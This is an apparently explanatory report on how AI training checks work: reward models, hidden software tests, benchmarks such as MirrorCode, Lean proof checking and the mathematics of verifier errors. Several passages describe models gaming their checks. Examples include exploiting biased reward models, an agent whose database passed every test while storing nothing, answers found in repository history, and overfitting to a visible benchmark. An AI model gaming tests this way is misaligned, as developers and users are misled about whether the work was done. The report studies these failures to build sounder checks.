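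Developers usually train a separate model, called a process reward model, on such labels so that they don't have to repeat the sampling for every new attempt. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these models can be biased and that a generator can learn to exploit them, whereas a trustworthy answer check is hard to exploit. According to Gupta and Joshi, it therefore uses step scores only when every attempt in a group fails. The answer check gives no signal in that case, so biased step scores do less harm.

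Mang and colleagues scored whole solutions instead of steps. They had Gemini write criteria for each problem and trained a small model to grade solutions against them. Writing the criteria takes one call to Gemini per problem, while having Gemini score every step of ten solutions would take about 200. With these grades as the reward, the share of 2024 AIME problems with a sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell by 71%. Gemini also judged the final results, which could favour a model trained on its criteria, but a comparison with human judgements found no sign of such bias.

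Proof problems require checking the complete argument. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score sample proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0, then trained a verifier to predict the scores and list the flaws. The verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing flaws, so they trained another model to check whether the listed flaws were real. By the last two rounds of training, the two checks could label new proofs without human help, and the labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

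The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs, so this result doesn't depend on the model's own verifier. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. Checking 64 attempts against an answer key would have taken 64 short comparisons.

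## Programs checked by running them

Two correct programs for the same job may share almost no lines, so a developer has to check a model's code by running it and looking at what it does, not by comparing it with a stored solution. Such tests can accept a correct program that nobody had thought of. However, they take more work to set up than an answer key, because the code needs somewhere to run, and they are more likely to accept a wrong attempt.

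### From a repository to a training environment

A repository holds a software project's files and a history of every saved change, or commit. Suppose a calendar library once accepted 29 February 1900 as a valid date. It shouldn't have, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A programmer fixed the bug and added a test for it. A developer can turn this old bug into a training task in five steps:

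1. Restore the files to their state just before the fix and put them in a container, a self-contained system with its own files and software that starts in the same state every time.
2. Write an instruction, such as "The library accepts 29 February 1900. Find the cause and fix it."
3. Set aside two groups of hidden tests. The first group fails on the broken code and should pass after a repair. The second group already passes and should keep passing, which catches repairs that break something else.
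4. Let the model read files, run commands and edit code inside the container. When it finishes, run the hidden tests and give a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
5. Delete the container and start a fresh copy for the next attempt.

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so the container has to be reset to the same starting point before each attempt. The developer can check the setup by running the hidden tests on the programmer's original fix. If the fix fails, something is wrong with the tests or the container. The developer also has to delete the repository's later commits, since models have found the answers to such tasks there.

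### What environments cost and who builds them

Tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain report that an especially complex software task can cost around $20,000, though this is rare. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive use costs four to five times as much. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks. Compute costs far more. OpenAI's research and development compute was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026.

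The sellers of these environments include specialised startups and older data companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to supply mainly human-labelled data. One of the startups, Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million in 2026 from investors including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). AI developers also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

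Barber and Denain's interviewees found it harder to manage experts and check their work than to find them. The difficulty of the tasks also needs checking. Several interviewees wanted a model to solve a new task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because a task it never solves may be impossible. A second person can instead solve the task without seeing the answer. Once a model passes about 70% of the time, a developer might drop the task.

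### Generating tasks automatically

A project's history contains a limited number of well-tested fixes, so developers also create tasks themselves. This takes little effort because breaking a program is easier than repairing it.

A script or a model inserts a bug by changing a line of working code, perhaps replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and then runs the project's existing tests. If some of them fail, the change becomes a task, with the failing tests as the check and the original code as a known solution. If none fail, the change either made no difference or affected something the tests don't cover, and the developer discards it.

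Removing a feature creates a larger task. For example, the developer deletes the code that converts dates between calendars, hides its tests, and asks the model to write the feature again. The instruction has to be fairly detailed, because the hidden tests may call a function by a name that the model couldn't guess.

Many projects have too few tests for either method, so a developer may ask a model to write some. The developer can keep only the tests that pass on the working code and fail on the broken version. This removes tests that wrongly reject the known solution, but the remaining tests may still accept incorrect solutions.

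Automatic generation, like building an equation from its solutions, may produce tasks that are too much alike. Erdil and colleagues argue that generated tasks cover a narrower range and give weaker training signals than tasks made by hand. In August 2025 they predicted that within about a year developers would favour quality and spend a few thousand dollars on each task. The prices Barber and Denain later heard were mostly lower, though far above the cost of running a script.

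### What tests miss

A test suite runs a program on a sample of its possible inputs, but the program is correct only if it works on all of them. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many for any suite to cover.

Suppose a model repairs the calendar library with a rule that makes every fourth year a leap year. This rule is wrong for three years in each 400-year cycle, or 0.75% of years. If a program is wrong on a share q of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the error is (1 − q)ⁿ. For the leap-year error, that chance is 98% with three random years, 45% with 105, and below 1% only with 612 or more. A programmer who knows the correct rule would test 1900, so a few well-chosen tests can work better than hundreds of random ones, but only for mistakes that somebody anticipated.

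*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, has an average of about three tests per task, while its extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. According to Gupta and Joshi, using 80 times as many tests on HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, lowered models' pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9%. HumanEval's own reference solutions were wrong in 11% of cases.

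But a program that fails the larger suite isn't always wrong. Zhang examined 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original MBPP tests and failed the extra ones. Only about 48% were confirmed as real bugs, and in many of the others the tests were at fault. A fall in the pass rate can therefore overstate how many incorrect programs the smaller suite had accepted.

Tests for real repositories have similar gaps. In a 2026 audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be incorrect but still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of real software repairs, and for at least 25% of tasks in R2E-Gym, another collection of coding environments. With one try per task, the figure for SWE-bench Verified was 18.4%.

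These figures show how many test suites can be made to accept a wrong program, not how often an ordinary attempt produces one that passes. The audit also offers some evidence on ordinary attempts. Zhang notes that the audit examined 134 public model submissions and found inflated pass rates on the tasks with weak tests. Rerunning the tests doesn't catch the errors, because a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time. The effect on a model trained with such tests depends on whether it learns to produce those programs more often.

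When a model is asked for better tests, the new tests may reject correct programs instead of accepting wrong ones. In the same audit, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected even the reference patch. A developer who has a reference patch can find the defective tests by running them against it, but would then have to discard most of the tests the model wrote.

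Testing a general rule instead of individual examples also widens coverage. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, recommends property-based tests, in which a programmer states a property that should always hold and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to try to break it. For example, sorting a list should never change what it contains. When the tool finds a failure, it looks for the smallest input that still causes it. But a single property rarely specifies everything a function should do. A function that returns every list unchanged passes the sorting test, so the programmer also has to require that the result is in order.

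Lorica (2026) explains in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that even thousands of generated inputs are a sample, whereas a formal proof can cover every input its assumptions allow. Developers also learn little from tests about how well a program is designed. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others.

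### The database that stored nothing

More tests help when the suite checks the right thing on too few inputs, but they may not help when the developer has left out part of the task.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task, that had to speed up a key-value store. A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made the store six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The values in the benchmark followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one when it was requested.

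Krentsel and colleagues identify two failures. The first, which they call a requirement gap, is that the written requirements never said the store must keep whatever values its users supply. They admit they hadn't thought to say so. The second is a model gap, where "model" means the assumed conditions of use. The benchmark used predictable values, but real users store arbitrary ones.

The program would have passed a million more tests with values from the same pattern. Random values would have exposed it, because the program couldn't have calculated them. That would have fixed the benchmark but not the written requirements, which could still have left out something else, such as keeping the data after a crash. Krentsel's team point out that a formal proof wouldn't close either gap, because it can only show that a program meets the stated requirements under the stated conditions.

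They also distinguish these gaps from an evaluation gap, in which a program breaks a stated requirement and the tests don't detect it, as with the leap-year mistake. Extra tests can narrow an evaluation gap, and a proof can close it for fixed requirements and conditions. For the other two gaps, somebody has to notice what is missing, often after the program is in use.

### An existing program as the reference

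If a working program already does the job, a developer can test a new one by giving both the same input and comparing the results, without writing down the expected outputs. Unlike an answer key, the reference program supplies the right output for any input, so the number of tests depends mainly on how much compute the developer wants to use. Comparing two calendar libraries on every year from 1 to 9999 takes a moment and will expose a leap-year mistake in one of them.

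When a programmer ports software to another language and wants it to behave exactly as before, Osmani recommends comparing the two versions on randomly chosen inputs. The comparison should include side effects as well as outputs, according to CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification* (2026). For example, two programs may print the same message while only one saves the file.

Reconstructing a video game's source code from the finished program is another suitable task. If the rebuilt code compiles to the same machine code as the original, the two programs behave the same on every input, so no tests are needed. An exact match usually requires the original compiler and settings, and it rules out improvements. Without one, the developer has to compare how the two games behave.

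CodeReport Global describes a project by Maurice Heumann that started without a clear check and, after a month, still had not defined what counted as correct. By then, four agents had translated about 80% of a game, and the game could start and load maps. But the code still had wrong data types and memory layouts, and in places it replaced fast memory reads with much slower lookups. Heumann estimates that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens in all.

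Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the research group METR, uses this kind of check for entire programs. A model gets a program's documentation and some example tests. It can run the program any number of times but can't see the source code or use the internet. It must write a new version whose output matches the original's exactly. The 25 programs include file utilities, compression tools and interpreters for programming languages.

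Each program has hundreds to thousands of test cases. A model that saw them all could store the expected outputs in a table, so Epoch AI hides about a third of the test cases. It also scores the new program in a separate container without the original, because a model could otherwise write a short program that forwards every request to the original. When the researchers told a model to cheat, it never succeeded against the current setup.

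Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one on a rarely used command for editing dates. The benchmark requires a perfect score, so the task counts as unsolved. Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at the benchmark's launch with 56%, while every model failed the most complex tasks.

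The original programs are open source, so the models had probably seen their code in pre-training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild others they did show signs of having memorized. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, although it may have helped.

MirrorCode is a benchmark, but developers could also use its method for training, and there is plenty of existing software to work with. In *ProgramBench*, a similar benchmark, models have to rebuild 200 open-source projects from compiled programs and documentation. The main limitation of the method is that it needs an existing program as a reference. Correct behavior is also defined as whatever that program does, so a model has to reproduce its bugs.

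### Programs scored on a number

Some programs must meet goals beyond correctness, such as running fast or using little memory. A developer can give them a numerical score, which provides more information than a pass or fail and still distinguishes between attempts when they all work.

*Bespoke OLAP* (Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) used repeated correctness checks and timing to generate database engines, each built for one known set of queries. On a single processor thread, the engines were 11 times faster in total running time than the established database DuckDB on one benchmark and 45 times faster on another. Much of the speedup comes from giving up generality, since DuckDB has to handle any query.

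Specialising is a problem if the user wanted a general program. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu had an agent spend a month speeding up a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. The agent fitted the engine closely to the benchmark it could see. Performance on other searches became acceptable only after Luu warned the agent about a second, hidden benchmark.

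AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies scores of this kind to open problems in mathematics and computing. The user provides a starting program and an evaluator, which is a second program that runs each candidate and returns its score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a promising program from a database of earlier attempts and puts it in a prompt, along with other good programs and their scores.
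2. Google's Gemini models suggest changes to the code.
3. The evaluator scores the changed program, often on easy cases first so that it can reject bad candidates cheaply.
4. The database stores the new program and its score. It keeps a varied set of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual entries. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 7 instead of 8 for 2-by-2 matrices, and applying it twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 for 4-by-4 ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 when the entries are complex numbers. It was improving programs that search for multiplication methods, and each program's score depended on how few multiplications its methods needed. A computer can expand such a method algebraically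 and confirm that it gives the right product for every pair of matrices, so the result doesn't depend on testing a sample of inputs.

AlphaEvolve uses compute to improve a program without improving the model that writes it. Gemini's parameters don't change during the search, and what the system learns about matrices stays in its database. For the next problem, AlphaEvolve needs a new evaluator and starts with the same Gemini.

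The search also needs only one success, so it can fail thousands of times, and people can examine the successful program closely before they use it. Training needs successes on many different problems, because thousands of variations on one matrix program would teach a model little about repairing a calendar library. Training with GRPO also aims to raise the average reward of a model's attempts, whereas only the best attempt matters in a search.

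In *Training a 4B model to produce 81% faster query plans than Postgres*, Bansal (2026) used the measured speed of query plans to train the model that suggested them. For each database query, the model, which has 4 billion parameters, suggested several plans for running it, and the database Postgres timed each one against its own default. In Bansal's example, the default takes 118 milliseconds. A plan that takes 74 milliseconds gets a reward of +0.47, and one that takes 163 gets −0.32. The reward is the natural logarithm of the speed-up, so doubling the speed and halving it give rewards of equal size and opposite sign. Training on these rewards updates the model's parameters, so what it learns from one query can affect the plans it suggests for others.

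A developer could combine the two approaches by running searches on many problems and training a model on the best programs. The AlphaEvolve paper suggests a similar next step. Each new problem needs its own evaluator, so the number of evaluators would limit the variety of the training data.

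## Proofs checked by a computer

A mathematical proof covers every case at once, which a test suite can't do. If the proof is written in Lean, a computer can check it. Like the rules of Go, Lean doesn't need an answer key, so it can also check attempts at problems that nobody has solved.

### How Lean works

Most programming languages give each piece of data a type, such as "number" or "text", and report an error if a program puts text where a number belongs. Lean applies the same idea to mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term, or piece of data, of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

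This two-line example proves that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the statement and the second is the proof, a small function. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. The function takes such a pair, called h, and returns it with its parts swapped, so the result has type "Q and P", as the statement requires. If the function returned h unchanged, the result would have type "P and Q", and Lean would reject the proof.

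People and models rarely write out the whole term. They use tactics, which are commands that search for one. In an example on the Lean home page, the single word "grind" proves that no whole numbers x and y satisfy a particular set of four inequalities. A proof can also use any theorem in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

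A bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because a small program called the kernel checks every step of the finished term. A false theorem can pass only if the kernel has a bug or the proof relies on a false axiom (an axiom is a statement Lean accepts without proof). Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a false one is easy to spot.

### How far to trust the kernel

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that for years people found very few kernel bugs that could let a false theorem through. Then AI models became good at finding them. In July 2026 an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, passed the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

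The false proof had also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of a separate bug. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) used this case to question the value of independent checkers, and reported no known case where one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI cybersecurity model had helped find more kernel bugs and that nanoda caught all of them. That is a good reason to run a second, up-to-date checker.

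Breitner then supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a formally verified checker, which means it comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent. The proof covers con-leche's source code, so a compiler bug could still cause errors. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers.

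A developer training a model to program could in principle ask for such proofs instead of running unit tests. Someone would first have to state formally what each program should do, which is often difficult. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that the programmers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise its formal specification many times before it matched what they intended.

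The software around the kernel can also fail. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug that made older versions of Lean report success for proofs the kernel hadn't properly checked. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. A developer who uses Lean to assign rewards therefore has to confirm that the kernel accepted the proof, not just that no error message appeared.

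### Why checking stays cheap

Finding a proof can take millions of failed attempts, but the kernel checks only the steps in the finished proof. The compute needed for checking therefore depends on what those steps contain, not on how long the search took.

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, takes up about 62 gigabytes in the form that independent checkers read. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the checker con-leche verified it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, or about three and a half thread-hours. Another checker, Nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 threads.

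Very long proofs need large machines. Compiling a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exhausted an ordinary computer's memory but succeeded on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. De Moura says that current methods of independent checking won't scale to the billion-line libraries some people are proposing. Checking can also slow training, as it did in Li and Shi's experiments.

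Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so a proof with one missing step fails even if the idea is right and a mathematician could fill the gap in a minute. A failed search also does not show whether the statement is false or just hard to prove.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof uses a proof checker to produce training data. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a language model combined with the reinforcement learning algorithm from AlphaZero.

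AlphaZero could generate as many chess games as it needed, but AlphaProof needed statements to prove, and people had written few in formal languages. The team therefore fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It started with about one million problems, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) puts the number of formal problems at 80 million. The team had to translate only the questions, because the kernel can check a proof without a reference solution.

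AlphaProof searched for both a proof and a disproof of each formal statement. Whenever Lean accepted one, training made the model more likely to produce similar steps. The improved model could then solve harder problems, and those solutions became the next round of training data. This continued for weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students.

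Searching for disproofs also makes translation errors less harmful. If the translator turns "every positive whole number" into "every whole number from 0 up", and the claim fails at 0, AlphaProof can disprove the mistranslated claim. The disproof doesn't answer the original question, but it is still correct mathematics that AlphaProof can learn from.

During the competition, AlphaProof generated variations of the problems and trained on its proofs of these variations until it could solve the originals. If a problem concerns all whole numbers, for example, a variation might cover only the even ones or add a helpful assumption.

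AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They had easier conditions than the students. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

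Results improved quickly after that. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. On the 2025 Putnam competition, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in Lean, and AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Several of these systems have since been applied to research mathematics.

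### The formal proofs of 2026

Translating a known proof into a formal language used to take years. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 AI models began to do this translation on a large scale. Mathematicians call this automatic formalisation. In May a group at Meta formalised much of 26 mathematics textbooks.

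In September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Its model wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the argument follows a 1995 account of the original proof. The company Axiom later announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems.

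The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, had no known proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof as a Lean library of 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four points:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The library compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
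- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several proof checkers accept the proof, including Lean's kernel and con-leche.

The proof also relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to Sutherland.

The Riemann proof is evidence that AI can find new arguments, while the other two mainly show that it can fill in the steps that published proofs leave out. In all three cases, Lean certified a finished result, whereas AlphaProof used accepted proofs to train the model for its next attempts.

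These libraries could also become training data. The Fermat library alone is about five times the size of Mathlib, and the kernel has accepted every proof in it. But it may be less valuable than its size suggests. Earlier in 2026, the company Math Inc. produced about 500,000 lines on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, and later pruning cut them to about 200,000.

### When the statement is wrong

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena illustrates this with a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This compiles without an error. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it can compile.

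Lean's arithmetic conventions can also cause mistakes. Division by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. As a result, the obvious-looking claim that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n is false in Lean, because both sides are 0 when n = 0.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such mistakes by running automatic checks on 13 released versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems. The versions contain about 10,000 problems, and the checks produced 4,833 findings. That total isn't an error rate, because most findings are warnings, such as a division where the divisor isn't guaranteed to be nonzero, and the same problem can appear in several versions. A computer could certify the defect for 398 findings, half of which came from a single collection that used axioms where it shouldn't have.

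Some defects make a problem impossible to solve. Ammanamanchi's team took 20 problems with proven defects, and two proving models solved none of them. After the team corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. In training, impossible problems waste attempts unless the model also searches for disproofs.

Other defects make a problem too easy. If a statement contains contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them, and the proof may take one line. The AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of an open problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős (number 124 in an online collection), but that version was weaker than the one Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

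Translation errors matter more when a developer wants to reward an answer to the original question. The method mentioned earlier, which rewards a majority answer only if Lean accepts a proof of it, must first translate the question and answer into a formal statement. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for this pipeline, so about 15 of every 100 answers it accepts are wrong. The rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested on mathematics wrongly accepted about one in 100 or fewer, though on different problems. Kernel bugs are far too rare to explain the difference, so most of the errors presumably come from translation. AlphaProof avoided this problem in training because it treated each translated statement as a problem in its own right.

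Language models can help review translations, but they raise many false alarms. In Ammanamanchi's test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

Reviewing a statement is much easier if it is short and uses established definitions. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line in Mathlib: if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement in Mathlib well before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted that statement to make the proof work.

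The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena reports no known claim that anyone has checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system could prove it. A wrong definition could easily have left a real group off the list and made the theorem false. But the proof can't rule out a mistake that weakens the theorem, such as a definition that includes groups that don't belong.

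Sometimes the formal statement is fine but isn't the theorem the paper announces. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which about 290 came with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof it accompanies. A model that has to produce a proof Lean accepts may repair or replace steps from the written one. Lean's acceptance then supports the formal theorem, but not every step of the written proof. This makes little difference for training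 a formal prover, because the accepted proof is the data. It matters much more to a developer who wants to use the written proofs as examples of correct reasoning.

### What a proof checker doesn't judge

The kernel checks only whether a proof is valid, so it would accept a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis just as it accepts one of 2 + 2 = 4. A model that earned a reward for every new theorem could therefore collect rewards indefinitely by proving sums. AlphaProof's training avoided this by starting from problems that people had thought worth asking, so it relied on human judgement about what is interesting.

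Mathematicians disagree about how much to formalise and how fast. One project that Hales describes aims to translate all known mathematics into code, and its founder talks of a trillion lines. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that rushing it would waste resources and probably do lasting damage.

The kernel also doesn't reward clear explanations. Both the long and pruned versions of the sphere-packing proof are valid, although the pruned version is less than half as long. A developer who wants readable proofs needs another verifier, such as a model that grades written arguments.

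Two independent checkers accepted the complete announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the day of its release, but the Lean and Mathlib communities were still looking forward to work that would explain its new ideas. Explaining the proof became a separate project. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a reading guide, groups the library's 175,187 modules into 14 components and summarises the argument in three steps.

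## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

Lean's kernel almost never accepts a false proof, but most verifiers are less reliable. The damage from a verifier's errors depends on the error rate, but also on how hard the problems are and whether the model can learn to trigger the errors.

### Why hard problems yield dirtier data

Let τ be the share of correct attempts that a verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. If the solve rate is p, an attempt is correct and accepted with probability pτ, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted attempts that are correct, called the precision, is therefore:

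precision = pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem half the time, about 95% of the accepted attempts are correct. That share falls to 15% when the model solves the problem only 1% of the time, because wrong attempts then outnumber correct ones by 99 to 1. To bring it back to 95%, the verifier could accept only about one in 2,100 wrong attempts.

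Measurements on real verifiers show the same effect. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* reports how well the few public tests that come with programming problems filtered the output of a model with 4 billion parameters. The tests rejected 88% of the wrong programs on the TACO benchmark and 89% on LiveCodeBench. But 64.5% of the accepted programs were wrong on TACO, compared with 24% on LiveCodeBench, because the TACO problems were harder for the model. By the formula, about 6% of the model's programs were correct on TACO and about 25% on LiveCodeBench.

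False positives also make training data look easier to produce than it is. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) show in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that the average number of attempts until the verifier accepts one is 1/(pτ + (1 − p)f). On the problem with a 1% solve rate, that is 17 attempts, compared with 111 for a verifier with the same τ and no false positives. The worse verifier fills a dataset more than six times as fast, but 85% of what it adds is wrong.

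### Why more attempts don't solve the problem

Suppose a developer makes N attempts at a problem and picks one of the accepted attempts at random. Let s = pτ + (1 − p)f, the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^N, and the chosen attempt is correct with probability pτ/s. Multiplying the two gives:

success after N attempts = (pτ/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

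As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so success approaches the precision but never exceeds it. The table shows this for the same verifier at a 1% solve rate.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the chosen one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 15.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 15.4% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on the short Python problems of HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and the larger test suites to determine which programs were actually correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, the passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could bring those models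 up to GPT-4o's accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues also worked out how many attempts to make when wrong programs do harm. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free compute. Easy problems pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where precision is low. They suspected that datasets built by rejection sampling face the same limit, but didn't train any models to test this.

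The models in that study are old, but the formula still applies. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extends it to problems of varying difficulty and to verifiers whose mistakes are correlated. Correlation matters when a developer tries to improve a weak verifier by running it repeatedly. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised τ by 2.6% and f by 5.2%, so overall precision fell slightly. Extra judgements raise the ceiling only if they increase the ratio of τ to f. This happened on a set of graduate-level science questions, where f fell by a quarter and accuracy with 64 attempts rose by 4.8 points.

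Iyengar also found that a fixed set of tests accepts a larger share of the wrong programs when they come from a stronger model. On HumanEval, f ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl's result because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. If it solves 90% of problems and every correct program passes, an f of 31% still gives a precision of 97%. On problems it solves only 10% of the time, the same f would give a precision of 26%. Developers have to train on such hard problems as a model improves, so a test suite that was good enough for one model may be too weak for its successor.

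### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Reinforcement learning can cope with surprisingly dirty rewards if the errors are random. Suppose each correct attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability τ and each wrong attempt earns it with probability f. The average reward is pτ + (1 − p)f. Compared with that average, the two kinds of attempt score:

correct: (1 − p)(τ − f)

wrong: −p(τ − f)

Random errors multiply the whole learning signal by J = τ − f, known as Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0.85 for the verifier in the example. Flipping 40% of all rewards at random gives τ = 0.6, f = 0.4 and J = 0.2.

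GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treated training as a competition between correct and wrong solutions to a problem. In the simplest version, with η as the learning rate, the solve rate changes at this speed:

dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

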